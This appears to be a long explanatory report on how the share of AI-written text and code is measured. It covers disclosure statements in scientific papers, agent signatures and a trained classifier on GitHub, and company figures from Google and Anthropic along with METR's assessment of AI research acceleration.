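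That does not prove that the other 95% deceived the journal, although readers would not have been told about the AI use either way. Authors declared AI use on the form for 4.1% of manuscripts, while the detector flagged 2.7% of published articles, so some authors may have told the editors but left the statement out of the paper.

### Why authors stay silent

Many authors don't know what they are supposed to declare. In a survey of more than 2,600 researchers, described in Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026), 74% were unsure about this and only 36% kept records of their AI use. One respondent admitted to making any AI use undetectable because the rules were so unclear. Computer scientists have the same problem. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined the policies of the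 field's four main societies and found that none specified which details a disclosure statement should contain.

Some authors also fear that declaring AI use will harm how others see their work, a worry shared by 44% in the Oxford University Press survey. Experiments suggest that this fear is justified for heavy AI use but not for light use. In one that Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, people rated abstracts after being told how they had been written. Abstracts described as written by a person and edited by AI got the highest ratings for clarity, and those described as fully AI-written got the lowest for quality and trust. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found something similar when AI models reviewed papers. Being told that AI had assisted made no detectable difference to their ratings, but every model gave lower ratings when told that AI had done all the work. Human reviewers might react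 differently.

If so, the authors who use AI most have the strongest reason not to declare it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that voluntary disclosure cannot work under these conditions, and compares the problem to a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Careful authors who declare their AI use risk being mistaken for careless ones, so they stop declaring it too.

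Authors also risk little by not declaring AI use. *Academ-AI* (2024), which documents undeclared AI text in published papers, contrasts this with conflicts of interest, which researchers disclose because hiding them has severe consequences. Undeclared AI use mostly comes to light when authors are careless. One paper in *Surfaces and Interfaces* began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic", according to Times Higher Education's *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*. The journal retracted the paper, partly for suspected undeclared AI use and partly for duplicated text and images. Without such a slip, an editor usually has at most an AI detector's result, which is weak evidence against an individual.

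Researchers' own accounts of how often they disclose AI use are hard to believe. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of about 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature. A third said they had never disclosed their AI use, but among medical researchers 70% said they always did. In the whole survey, 69% used AI at least occasionally. If medical researchers use AI at the same rate, nearly half of medical manuscripts should include a declaration, yet the rate on the JAMA Network's forms had reached only 4.2% by May 2025. Some of the AI use probably didn't involve a manuscript, and respondents may not count language help as something to disclose, but the gap is too large to accept the 70% as reported.

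### Venues where more authors declare

Disclosure rates are higher at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements about AI use in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference, and in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Both conferences have disclosure policies, and computer scientists may also see less stigma in using AI. Some ICLR authors declared that they had used no AI, so the share that disclosed using it is somewhat lower than 64%.

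Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers held in October 2025, required an AI as first author. Authors had to fill in a checklist on what the AI had done at each stage of the research. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Language models reviewed the rest, a human expert also reviewed each of the 79 best-scoring papers, and the conference accepted 48. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes an AI system that produced one of the accepted papers, reports that only five of the 48 were fully AI-generated. Authors had a reason to exaggerate AI use and none to hide it, so the checklists may overstate it, unlike journal declarations, which may understate it.

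Large publishers changed their rules in 2026 too. Springer Nature now considers how authors used AI and how much risk that creates, according to *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*. It treats language polishing as low risk and forbids using AI to generate conclusions. It has also started a journal for AI-augmented research. These changes could reduce the stigma of declaring routine AI help.

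RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that the medical journal *JAMA* no longer allows authors to use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor. At the JAMA Network's journals, declarations of AI use had been more common in letters than in research articles. Some letter writers may now keep using AI but stop declaring it, in which case declarations would fall faster than use.

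In mathematics, *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for mandatory, detailed disclosures of AI use and opens with one. That disclosure names the model, lists the tasks the model did, such as finding examples and helping with the bibliography, and states that a person wrote all the text.

### What declarations can be used for

Declarations are a poor measure of how many authors use AI, but they give information about why authors use it, which no detector can provide. Of the BMJ Group authors who declared AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing. At the JAMA Network, half of the declarations mentioned language and editing, and 8.2% mentioned drafting or generating content. But most statements are vague. Those in medical education averaged 43 words and used terms like "enhance" or "improve" without explaining what the AI had changed. Because readers penalise heavy AI use but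 not light editing, the statements are good evidence that many authors polish their text with AI, but not good evidence that few authors have AI write it for them.

Declared papers are also among the few real papers that researchers know to be AI-assisted, as co-author lines identify some AI-assisted code. Saad and Ting used them to calibrate their word counts in astronomy, and they can be used to test detectors as well. Of the 15 declared papers in *JAMA Network Open*, the detector flagged six, a detection rate of 40%. In March 2025 it flagged 11.3% of all the journal's articles. With an assumed false positive rate of 1%, the equation for the true share gives:

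β = (0.113 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) ≈ 0.26

About 26% of that month's articles would then be AI-assisted, more than twice the share that the detector flagged. But 15 papers are far too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. It could be anywhere from 16% to 68%, so the AI-assisted share could be anywhere from 15% to nearly 70%. Wolfrath and colleagues decided against such a calibration for this reason. Mohapatra and Pruthi's collection of 13,867 statements from the two computer science conferences is large enough to measure a detection rate precisely, at least for the kinds of AI use that authors admit.

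## Public code on GitHub: agent signatures and a trained classifier

Many coding agents automatically add a signature to their work that discloses AI use, whereas scientists have to write their own declarations. Researchers' counts of these signatures on GitHub for 2026 range from under 1% of commits to more than 40% of pull requests. Because agents don't sign everything, Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier in *Who is using AI to code?* to recognise AI-written code from the code itself.

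### Where agents leave signatures

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how a change usually reaches a shared project. A developer makes commits on a branch, a parallel version of the code that other developers can ignore until it is ready. The developer then opens a pull request, and others review it and merge it into the main branch. From time to time, the developers package the project's code as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

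Agents can leave traces at several of these steps. For *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compiled 196 rules for finding the traces of 63 tools. The main kinds are:

- Some agents, such as Devin and GitHub's Copilot agent, work under their own accounts, so the commit names the agent as its author.
- Others add themselves as co-authors. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, ends the commit message with a line that names Claude, while the developer remains the author.
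- A pull request can have a label, a note or a telltale branch name, such as one that begins with "copilot/". Researchers can find OpenAI's Codex only in this way, because it does not sign commits.
- Many projects contain instruction files for agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files show that someone prepared the project for an agent, but not which commits the agent wrote.

Agent signatures produce few false positives. Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 flagged commits and 400 flagged pull requests by hand. They found eight errors among the commits and one among the pull requests.

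Missing signatures are a much bigger problem, and they make a count of signatures a minimum estimate of agent use. A developer can switch off Claude Code's co-author line in a settings file, or let an agent write the code and then commit it by hand. Projects can also erase signatures by squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which explains a daily index of coding agents, lists 12 of 34 agents as leaving no public trace that the index can detect.

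The results also depend on whether researchers search commits or pull requests. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, found almost entirely different groups of agents in the two. The agents' pull requests also contained more new features and less maintenance than their commits.

### From under 1% to more than 40%

RedMonk counted commits in fifteen projects, and a later scan counted them in 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages. Paul Kinlan counted all public commits, and Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* summarises his results. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) give shares of pull requests, the latter using GitHub's own figures. Robbes and colleagues counted projects with any trace of an agent since January 2025.

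| Count | Unit | Population | Date | Share with an agent trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | Commits | Fifteen widely used projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| Scan of heavily used packages | Commits | 5,682 repositories | First half of 2026 (July 2026) | 4.13% (5.32%) |
| Kinlan, in Conffab | Commits | All public commits | Week of 16 March 2026 | About 5% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests | 1,990 recent public ones | Late November 2026 | 17.8% |
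| Robbes and colleagues | Projects | 128,018 established projects | 21 February 2026 | 22% to 29% |
| GitHub, in EconoTimes | Pull requests | Pull requests on GitHub | September 2026 | More than 40% |

The commit counts are more consistent than they appear. The monthly rate for the heavily used packages passed 5% in March, when Kinlan found about 5% for all public commits. RedMonk's lower figure fits its preference for C projects. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026), 13.3% of public pull requests in C had an agent's mark in July 2026, compared with 23.9% in Python.

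Agent use is also very concentrated, so an average describes few projects well. Two of RedMonk's fifteen projects accounted for 73% of the marked commits, and nearly half of the fifteen had none. Among the heavily used packages, ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marked commits, and the typical active repository had none all year. Packages for Microsoft's .NET platform had a high share of 6.84%, but this fell to 0.88% without the repositories run by Microsoft's own organisations.

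RedMonk could not separate increased use of AI tools from increased signing, but counts for individual tools give some clues. In the heavily used packages, Claude Code's co-author lines rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026. Much of this increase probably came from increased use, because Anthropic released stronger models in February and co-author lines from other tools rose far less. The coding tool Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026 and about a million commits a month afterwards, because its developer had introduced a new way of marking AI work. Cursor already had many users, so most of that jump came from signing.

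Agent signatures can also disappear. Amplifying calls its counts for agents with their own bot accounts exact. In late November 2026 it counted 170 pull requests a week from GitHub's Copilot agent and nine from Google's agent Jules, compared with 13,954 and 22,843 in its August edition. Both counts fell by about 99% or more within the same four weeks. Two companies are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users at once, so it is more likely that the agents changed how they identify themselves and Amplifying's index no longer finds them. Amplifying, however, treats the Copilot decline as real.

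### How much the shares of pull requests can be trusted

Amplifying's 17.8% comes from a sample of 1,990 pull requests, which covers about two minutes of public activity on GitHub. Claude Code marked about 1.9 million public pull requests a week in November, and its share was 17.5% in a count of one whole day. Together, these figures imply about 11 million public pull requests a week, or 1,000 a minute. The sample was probably not unusual, because Claude Code's share of it was 16.9%, close to its share for the whole day.

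The same edition reports 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages. This figure excludes repositories in other languages and seems to rely on search results, which Amplifying says can vary by 30% to 40% from one run to the next. The true public share could be between the two figures or above both, since neither includes unsigned work.

GitHub reports a still higher figure. It says agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, and that their share had risen from 17% in March to more than 40%. That implies at most 275 million pull requests in total that month. Amplifying's numbers imply fewer than 50 million public pull requests a month, so GitHub's figure probably includes many private ones. GitHub may also be able to identify agents that leave no public mark. But GitHub sells a coding agent, so it benefits if agents look popular.

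### Estimating the projects that hide their agents

Robbes and colleagues tried to estimate how many projects their search had missed. They began with 128,018 projects that had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and recent activity. Of these, 15,467 had instruction or settings files for agents, or a line in their Git settings that keeps such files out of the repository. Another 12,951 had neither, but had commits or pull requests signed by an agent. The two groups together make up 22% of the sample.

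Only 61% of the projects with agent files had any signed work. If signatures are just as common in the other projects that use agents, the 12,951 are 61% of the true number, which would be about 21,200. That raises the total to 29%. This calculation uses the equation β = q / d, where the detection rate d is measured on projects known to use agents. The scan of heavily used packages supports the rate, since 65% of its repositories with instruction files also had a signed commit.

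Robbes and colleagues call 29% their high estimate, but the true share could be higher. Developers who keep agent files out of a project may also be more likely to switch off signatures. If so, signatures would reveal fewer than 61% of these projects.

The share measured from instruction files alone varies widely with the sample. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found them in about 26% of 22,854 popular repositories in October 2026, while the scan of heavily used packages found them in 6% in July. Three months of growth explains part of the gap. The October sample also included only repositories active in the previous 90 days, whereas more than a third of the heavily used packages had gone a year without a commit.

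New projects use agents far more than old ones. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, found traces of agents in 72% to 76% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects at the time. The sample may overrepresent projects that use agents, because a new project qualified only if it had reached 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within a few months.

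The size of the commits suggests that much agent work in these new projects is unmarked. The median commit without an agent's mark added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. New projects have larger commits because developers are building from scratch, but that should affect marked commits too, and their median rose only from 30 lines to 42. Robbes and colleagues conclude that many of the supposedly human commits came from agents, although they say further study is needed.

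### Recognising AI-written functions

A classifier can detect AI-written code that has no agent signature. Daniotti et al. trained theirs on Python functions, blocks of code that each do one job. The human-written examples came mainly from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. Because programming style changes over time, they added human-written functions from benchmark sets for 2022 and 2024.

The researchers then generated AI-written functions that did the same jobs as the human-written ones. One language model described in English what each human function did, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a new function from that description. They used two models because a single model might have produced functions that resembled the originals too closely. They converted every function into a list of numbers that reflects its text, its comments and how data moves between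 its variables, and trained the classifier on these lists to distinguish human-written functions from AI-written ones.

The classifier scored 0.96 on a standard measure of ranking when tested on functions it had not seen in training. This means it rates a random AI-written function as more AI-like than a random human-written one 96% of the time. It also worked on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations, though somewhat less well.

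Daniotti et al. applied the classifier to 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by 100,097 developers in the United States and 60,000 in five other countries. By the end of 2024, AI had written an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. China and Russia were further behind. An earlier version of the study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), put Russia at 15.4% and China at 11.7%. It used a larger set of commits and gave 30.1% for the United States, so its figures are not exactly comparable with the later ones.

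The classifier probably detects mostly AI-written code. Its estimate of the American share was about zero in 2020 and rose sharply after the launches of Copilot and ChatGPT. A gradual change in how people write code would not produce jumps at those times.

The exact level is less certain. A few benchmark functions are too few to represent well how people wrote real code in 2024, so the classifier may label some newer human habits as AI. It may also miss functions that a person and a tool wrote together, because its AI examples were functions written entirely by a model. Many developers at the time used autocomplete, which suggests only a few lines at once.

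The sample covers only open-source Python. Within it, American developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%.

### What has happened since 2024

The 29% figure comes from a period before most coding agents existed. Claude Code launched in February 2025, and Robbes and colleagues found very few traces of agents in 2024. A count of signatures for the end of 2024 would have been near zero, while the classifier detected AI in more than a quarter of American functions.

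Agent traces have since spread quickly. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the same team estimated that 15% to 19% of projects had them in October 2025, 22% to 29% in February 2026, and 32% to 38% at the end of May. The increase is real, but this measure can hardly fall, because a project that has used an agent once usually keeps the evidence in its history.

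None of these later counts measures the share of functions AI writes now. That share is almost certainly well above 29%, given how much agents have improved and how many projects have adopted them. Only 23.9% of Python pull requests had an agent's mark in July 2026, but this figure is lower mainly because signatures miss much of the code AI writes.

### Six answers for one invented repository

Suppose a Python project merges 25 pull requests in a month, containing 100 commits and 200 new functions. AI had a part in 60 of the commits:

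- Claude Code wrote 20. One developer had switched off the co-author line, so only eight are signed. These eight are spread over four pull requests, whose descriptions also mention Claude.
- Codex wrote 12, in three pull requests with recognisable branch names.
- Developers wrote the other 28 with suggestions from their editor, which leaves no trace. In two cases they added a line by hand to say that AI had assisted.

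AI wrote 90 of the 200 functions. If each method worked perfectly on the evidence it uses, the results would be:

| Method | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | Commits with an agent as author or co-author | 8% |
| Scan of heavily used packages | The same, plus other written statements of AI help | 10% |
| Amplifying | Pull requests with an agent's mark | 28% |
| Daniotti et al. | Functions that AI wrote | 45% |
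| Complete usage records | Commits in which AI had any part | 60% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Projects with any trace of an agent | 100% |

All six percentages are correct and describe the same month of work, but small changes in how the project operates would affect them differently. If the project started squash merging and lost its co-author lines, RedMonk's share would drop to zero even though AI did as much as before. Robbes and colleagues also measure commits, using traces from pull requests. If a squashed pull request had an agent's trace, their measure would count the whole combined commit as AI-assisted, including any part that a person wrote.

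The invented project helps explain why Kinlan's 5% and Amplifying's 17.8% can both be right. One figure counts commits and the other counts pull requests, which are larger units, and the two counts are eight months apart, a period of rapid growth.

### More commits, but few more releases

The total number of commits is growing quickly too. Kinlan counted 27.7 million public commits in the last week of September 2025 and 57.8 million in a week of March 2026. Fewer than 3 million of the later total carried an AI agent's signature, so unsigned commits roughly doubled in less than six months. Some of that growth may come from new users and ordinary bots. If all of it were unsigned AI work, AI's share in March would be about 52% instead of 5%.

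Demirer and colleagues measured how much more developers produce once they adopt AI tools. They combined public GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers with internal usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. These records show when someone starts using Copilot, even if the code has no trace of it. They relied on public traces for Claude and Codex.

They compared each new user with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Using the earlier year mostly avoids counting people who use AI privately as non-users. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

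The effect shrinks at each step towards a finished product. The last column below shows what AI's share would be if developers' own output stayed the same and AI produced all the extra output.

| Unit | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool | AI share if it produced only the extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 74% |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 64% |
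| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

AI also replaces some work that people used to do, so the last column is an illustration, not an estimate. It shows that the same developers could have an AI share of 94% or 23%, depending on the unit. The extra lines and commits increase the denominator far more than they increase the amount of software people can install. Companies that report AI's share of their code are using the units at the top of this table.

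Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more code is a poor substitute for that work.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the tool seem to raise output more than it does. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and they found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption. Daniotti et al. found a much smaller effect, in which a developer who goes from no AI use to 29% makes 3.6% more commits. Their study ends before most agents appeared, but even the 40% increase for autocomplete is about ten times as large. Classifier errors may explain part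 of the gap, because they blur the difference between heavy and light users and make the effect look smaller.

Some projects skip human review, so it is not always a bottleneck. Amplifying examined 268 merged pull requests by agents in July and August 2026, from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark). Only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. In a slightly earlier sample, the rate was 79.5% for Copilot, 44.4% for Claude Code and 32% for Devin.

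These rates do not show how much agent code goes unread. A developer who opens a pull request with Claude Code counts as its author, so the index does not count any checking they did alone. Copilot's agent can open a pull request under its own account, and the person who assigned the task then counts as an independent reviewer. This could explain part of Copilot's high rate, but Devin also uses its own account and has one of the lowest rates.

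Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion total commits a month on GitHub, six times as many as a year earlier. That is far above the pace of 14 billion a year that Anthropic cited, so the two figures must count different things, and the denominator for AI's share depends on which source is used.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the additional software reaches users by tracking new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, most sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data cannot yet show which.

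## Google and Anthropic: what company records show

Counts of public code miss AI work that isn't labeled as such, but a company that runs its own coding tools can record that work directly. Google's AI share of 75% and Anthropic's of more than 80% both come from such records. A high share does not always mean faster research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI research even though AI wrote most of its production code.

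### What a company can log

A company can log which characters an engineer typed, which ones a tool inserted, how many of the inserted characters survived editing, and who approved the merge. The log can even include autocomplete suggestions.

The company still has to decide what to count. Suppose an engineer types 300 characters and an agent adds 1,700. The engineer then deletes 900 of the agent's characters and types 200 new ones. The agent wrote 1,700 of the 2,200 total characters, or 77%, but only 800 of the 1,300 that remain, or 62%. If the company counts whole changes instead, it would classify this one as AI work if any AI help is enough, but as human work if AI must have made the change alone.

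Logs have gaps too. If an engineer copies code from a chatbot in a browser, the log may show only that someone pasted text. A log can also show that a person approved a change, but not whether that person read it.

### Google's 25%, 50% and 75%

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* collects the figures Google has published on the share of its new code written by AI. That share was just over 25% in October 2024, about 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Google says its engineers review this code.

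Google did not define its main terms. "New code" could mean characters, lines or whole changes, with or without tests and settings files. "Generated by AI" could include a suggestion that an engineer accepted and then mostly rewrote. The three figures also may not all use the same definition. Over those 18 months, Google moved from tools that mostly completed lines to agents that make whole changes, and a method designed for the earlier tools may not suit the agents.

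A change in the mix of work can also change AI's share of new code. Google reports that agents and developers together completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. A migration rewrites existing code, for example to move it to a new system, and much of that work is repetitive. Suppose a company writes a million lines for new features, half of them with AI, and AI then rewrites another million lines in a migration. If the company counts the rewritten lines as new code, the AI share rises from 50% to 75%, even though AI still writes half of the code for new features.

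### Anthropic's 80% and its eightfold rise

Anthropic defines its May 2026 figure of 80% more clearly, as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. This share was in the low single digits before the company launched its agent Claude Code in February 2025. News reports do not always use this definition. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the leaders' broader estimate in the headline and the 80% figure in the text.

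Anthropic also reports how much code each engineer merges. The number of lines per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. (The introduction to the same publication gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Including 2025, when output was already rising, would make the multiple somewhat smaller.)

Comparing the two figures supports Anthropic's suggestion that 80% is more likely to be too low than too high. Suppose a typical engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by people, and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 lines come from somewhere else. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to write 60% more by hand than they did in 2024, so many of the 160 lines are probably Claude's work that the company failed to attribute, or code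 that other programs generated automatically. If engineers still wrote 100 lines by hand, people would account for only 12.5% of the total.

The eightfold rise is a less reliable measure of productivity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain. Engineers also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful but did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it probably would not have assigned anyone to the task.

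### What eight times the code means for research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tried to estimate how much more research a person completes when they produce eight times as much code. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The simplest version uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function. Research output depends on the amount of code, raised to the power β, and on the amount of everything else a researcher does, raised to the power 1 − β. Here β is the fraction of time that researchers spent coding before AI (it is unrelated to the AI share in the earlier equations). If code output rises by a factor M and nothing else changes, total output rises by

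U = M^β

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so β is 0.5. With M = 8, the formula gives the square root of 8, so eight times the code would mean about 2.8 times the research per person.

The formula assumes a particular trade-off between coding and other work. More code may help very little if researchers have no time to plan experiments or interpret results. Kwa therefore varied how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Over a wide range, the answer stayed within 3% of 2.8. When the two replace each other poorly, researchers shift time from coding to other research, so AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce eight times the code.

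At the extreme, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, AI must have made coding about 114 times as fast and researchers must spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which is hard to believe. Demirer and colleagues estimated an even lower elasticity, 0.25, between AI's output and human effort on GitHub. The two studies do not measure quite the same thing, but if the elasticity at Anthropic were that low, the eightfold rise would more likely be explained by many of the new lines having little value.

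Kwa also considers the possibility that AI uses more lines to do the same job. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers added about 1.83 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times the code, and the same formula gives 2.1 times the research. Researchers may also ask AI for tools that are barely worth having, or spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Considering all this, Kwa estimates about 2.5.

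If each researcher gets 2.5 times as much done, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, a 2.8-fold increase in each researcher's output raises the overall pace only 1.8-fold if computing power stays the same. This helps explain how Anthropic could report a steep rise in code in spring 2026 and still put its overall acceleration "well short of" a doubling.

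### Google DeepMind: most of the code, no significant speed-up

Google's October 2026 report covers its AI lab, Google DeepMind. AI wrote over 75% of production code, but agents generated only 11.9% of pull requests, and about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The last two figures are probably the same result stated two ways, because they add up to about 100%.

AI can write three quarters of the code while rarely working alone. Suppose agents produce 12 of 100 equally sized pull requests entirely. A person takes part in the other 88, but AI writes 72% of the code in those. AI's total share is then (12 + 88 × 0.72) / 100, or about 75%.

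GitHub's September figure of more than 40% also covers pull requests, but it counts those where an agent wrote the first draft. If a person then steered the agent or rewrote part of the draft, GitHub could count the change as agent work and Google could count it as a human contribution.

The lack of a speed-up is also compatible with a high AI share, because coding may be only a small part of the work. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 20 go to writing code and 80 to choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the project takes 85 days, so the lab works about 18% faster. Even if coding took no time, the lab would be only 25% faster. If half the time went to coding, as Kwa assumes, the same fourfold improvement would make the lab 60% faster.

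AI is also much weaker at some of the other work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a technique for training language models that matched a recent human invention they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human invention's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. An agent that writes all the code for a weak idea raises the AI share of code but contributes little to progress.

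Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google based its conclusion on an internal index of model capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited that to more computing power and organisational investment. The steady trend is evidence against a large acceleration, but it doesn't prove that AI made no difference. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, has since described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

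### Why surveys give lower shares

Outside the AI companies, much of the data on AI's share of code comes from surveys. The developer analytics company DX asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. Reock's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports that the average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Among daily AI users, it rose from 24.1% to 30.8%. Reock had expected a larger increase after much stronger models were released in late 2025, and suggests that most teams had not yet adapted their work to them.

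| Source | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | New code, not further defined | April 2026 | 75% |
| Anthropic | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude | May 2026 | Over 80% |
| Anthropic's leaders | All code, including scripts and experiments | 2026 | 90% or more |
| Google DeepMind | Production code | October 2026 | Over 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Pull requests that agents generated | October 2026 | 11.9% |
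| DX | Developers' own estimates for their merged code | First quarter of 2026 | 27.4% |

Part of the gap between DX's figures and those of the two AI companies must be real. Google and Anthropic build the tools, and their engineers can use the newest models first. The DX survey covers a much broader group of organisations, and its figures are slightly older.

But a survey and a log would give different figures even at the same company, because DX averages developers' percentages, while a log counts lines. Suppose nine developers each merge 1,000 lines, of which AI wrote 20%, and a tenth merges 20,000 lines, of which AI wrote 95%. If all ten answer correctly, the survey average is 27.5%. In the log, AI's share would be 20,800 of 29,000 lines, or 72%. Heavy AI users tend to produce more code, so the survey average will usually be lower than the share of lines.

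Developers also have to guess, since few of them track how many lines a tool wrote, and they may disagree about whether a suggestion they rewrote still counts as AI's. DX plans to compare their answers with an automatic measure from version control systems, which store a project's commits. The comparison could show how large the guessing error is, provided DX uses the same people and the same weighting for both.

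People are even worse at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with AI tools, so the result does not apply directly to Anthropic's staff, but it is a reason to be cautious about a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees. The median respondent reported about four times as much output with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

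Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and say how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, which it considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

### How far outsiders can check the figures

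Google and Anthropic both sell AI coding tools, so a high share of AI-written code in their own products is good advertising. Anthropic also used its figures to argue that the world should have the option of pausing AI development, and The Decoder notes that critics had already accused the company of fear-based marketing over its Mythos model. But a commercial motive doesn't make the numbers false. Anthropic published several caveats that weaken its own claims, and the check on lines per engineer suggests its reported share is, if anything, too low. Google has published too little about its method for anyone to run a similar check.

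In a safety report, by contrast, a company may prefer to find that AI is not speeding up its research, because a large speed-up would raise questions about whether it should release the model. Google's 75% figure and its finding of no significant acceleration each suit the setting in which the company published them, although both can be true.

Owen and Bye cite OpenAI's published account of how AI speeds up its research as part of the evidence that AI can do some of the work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites data on OpenAI's sharply rising internal spending on AI coding. Such spending shows that a company is using more AI, but it cannot be used to calculate the share of code that AI writes. An agent that fails ten times before it succeeds costs more than one that succeeds on its first try, though both may add the same number of lines.

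The closest thing to an outside audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR set out to determine whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speedup came from AI, rather than to measure the AI share of code.

METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, and did about as much work as two or three full-time employees would have, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or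 unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, where Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

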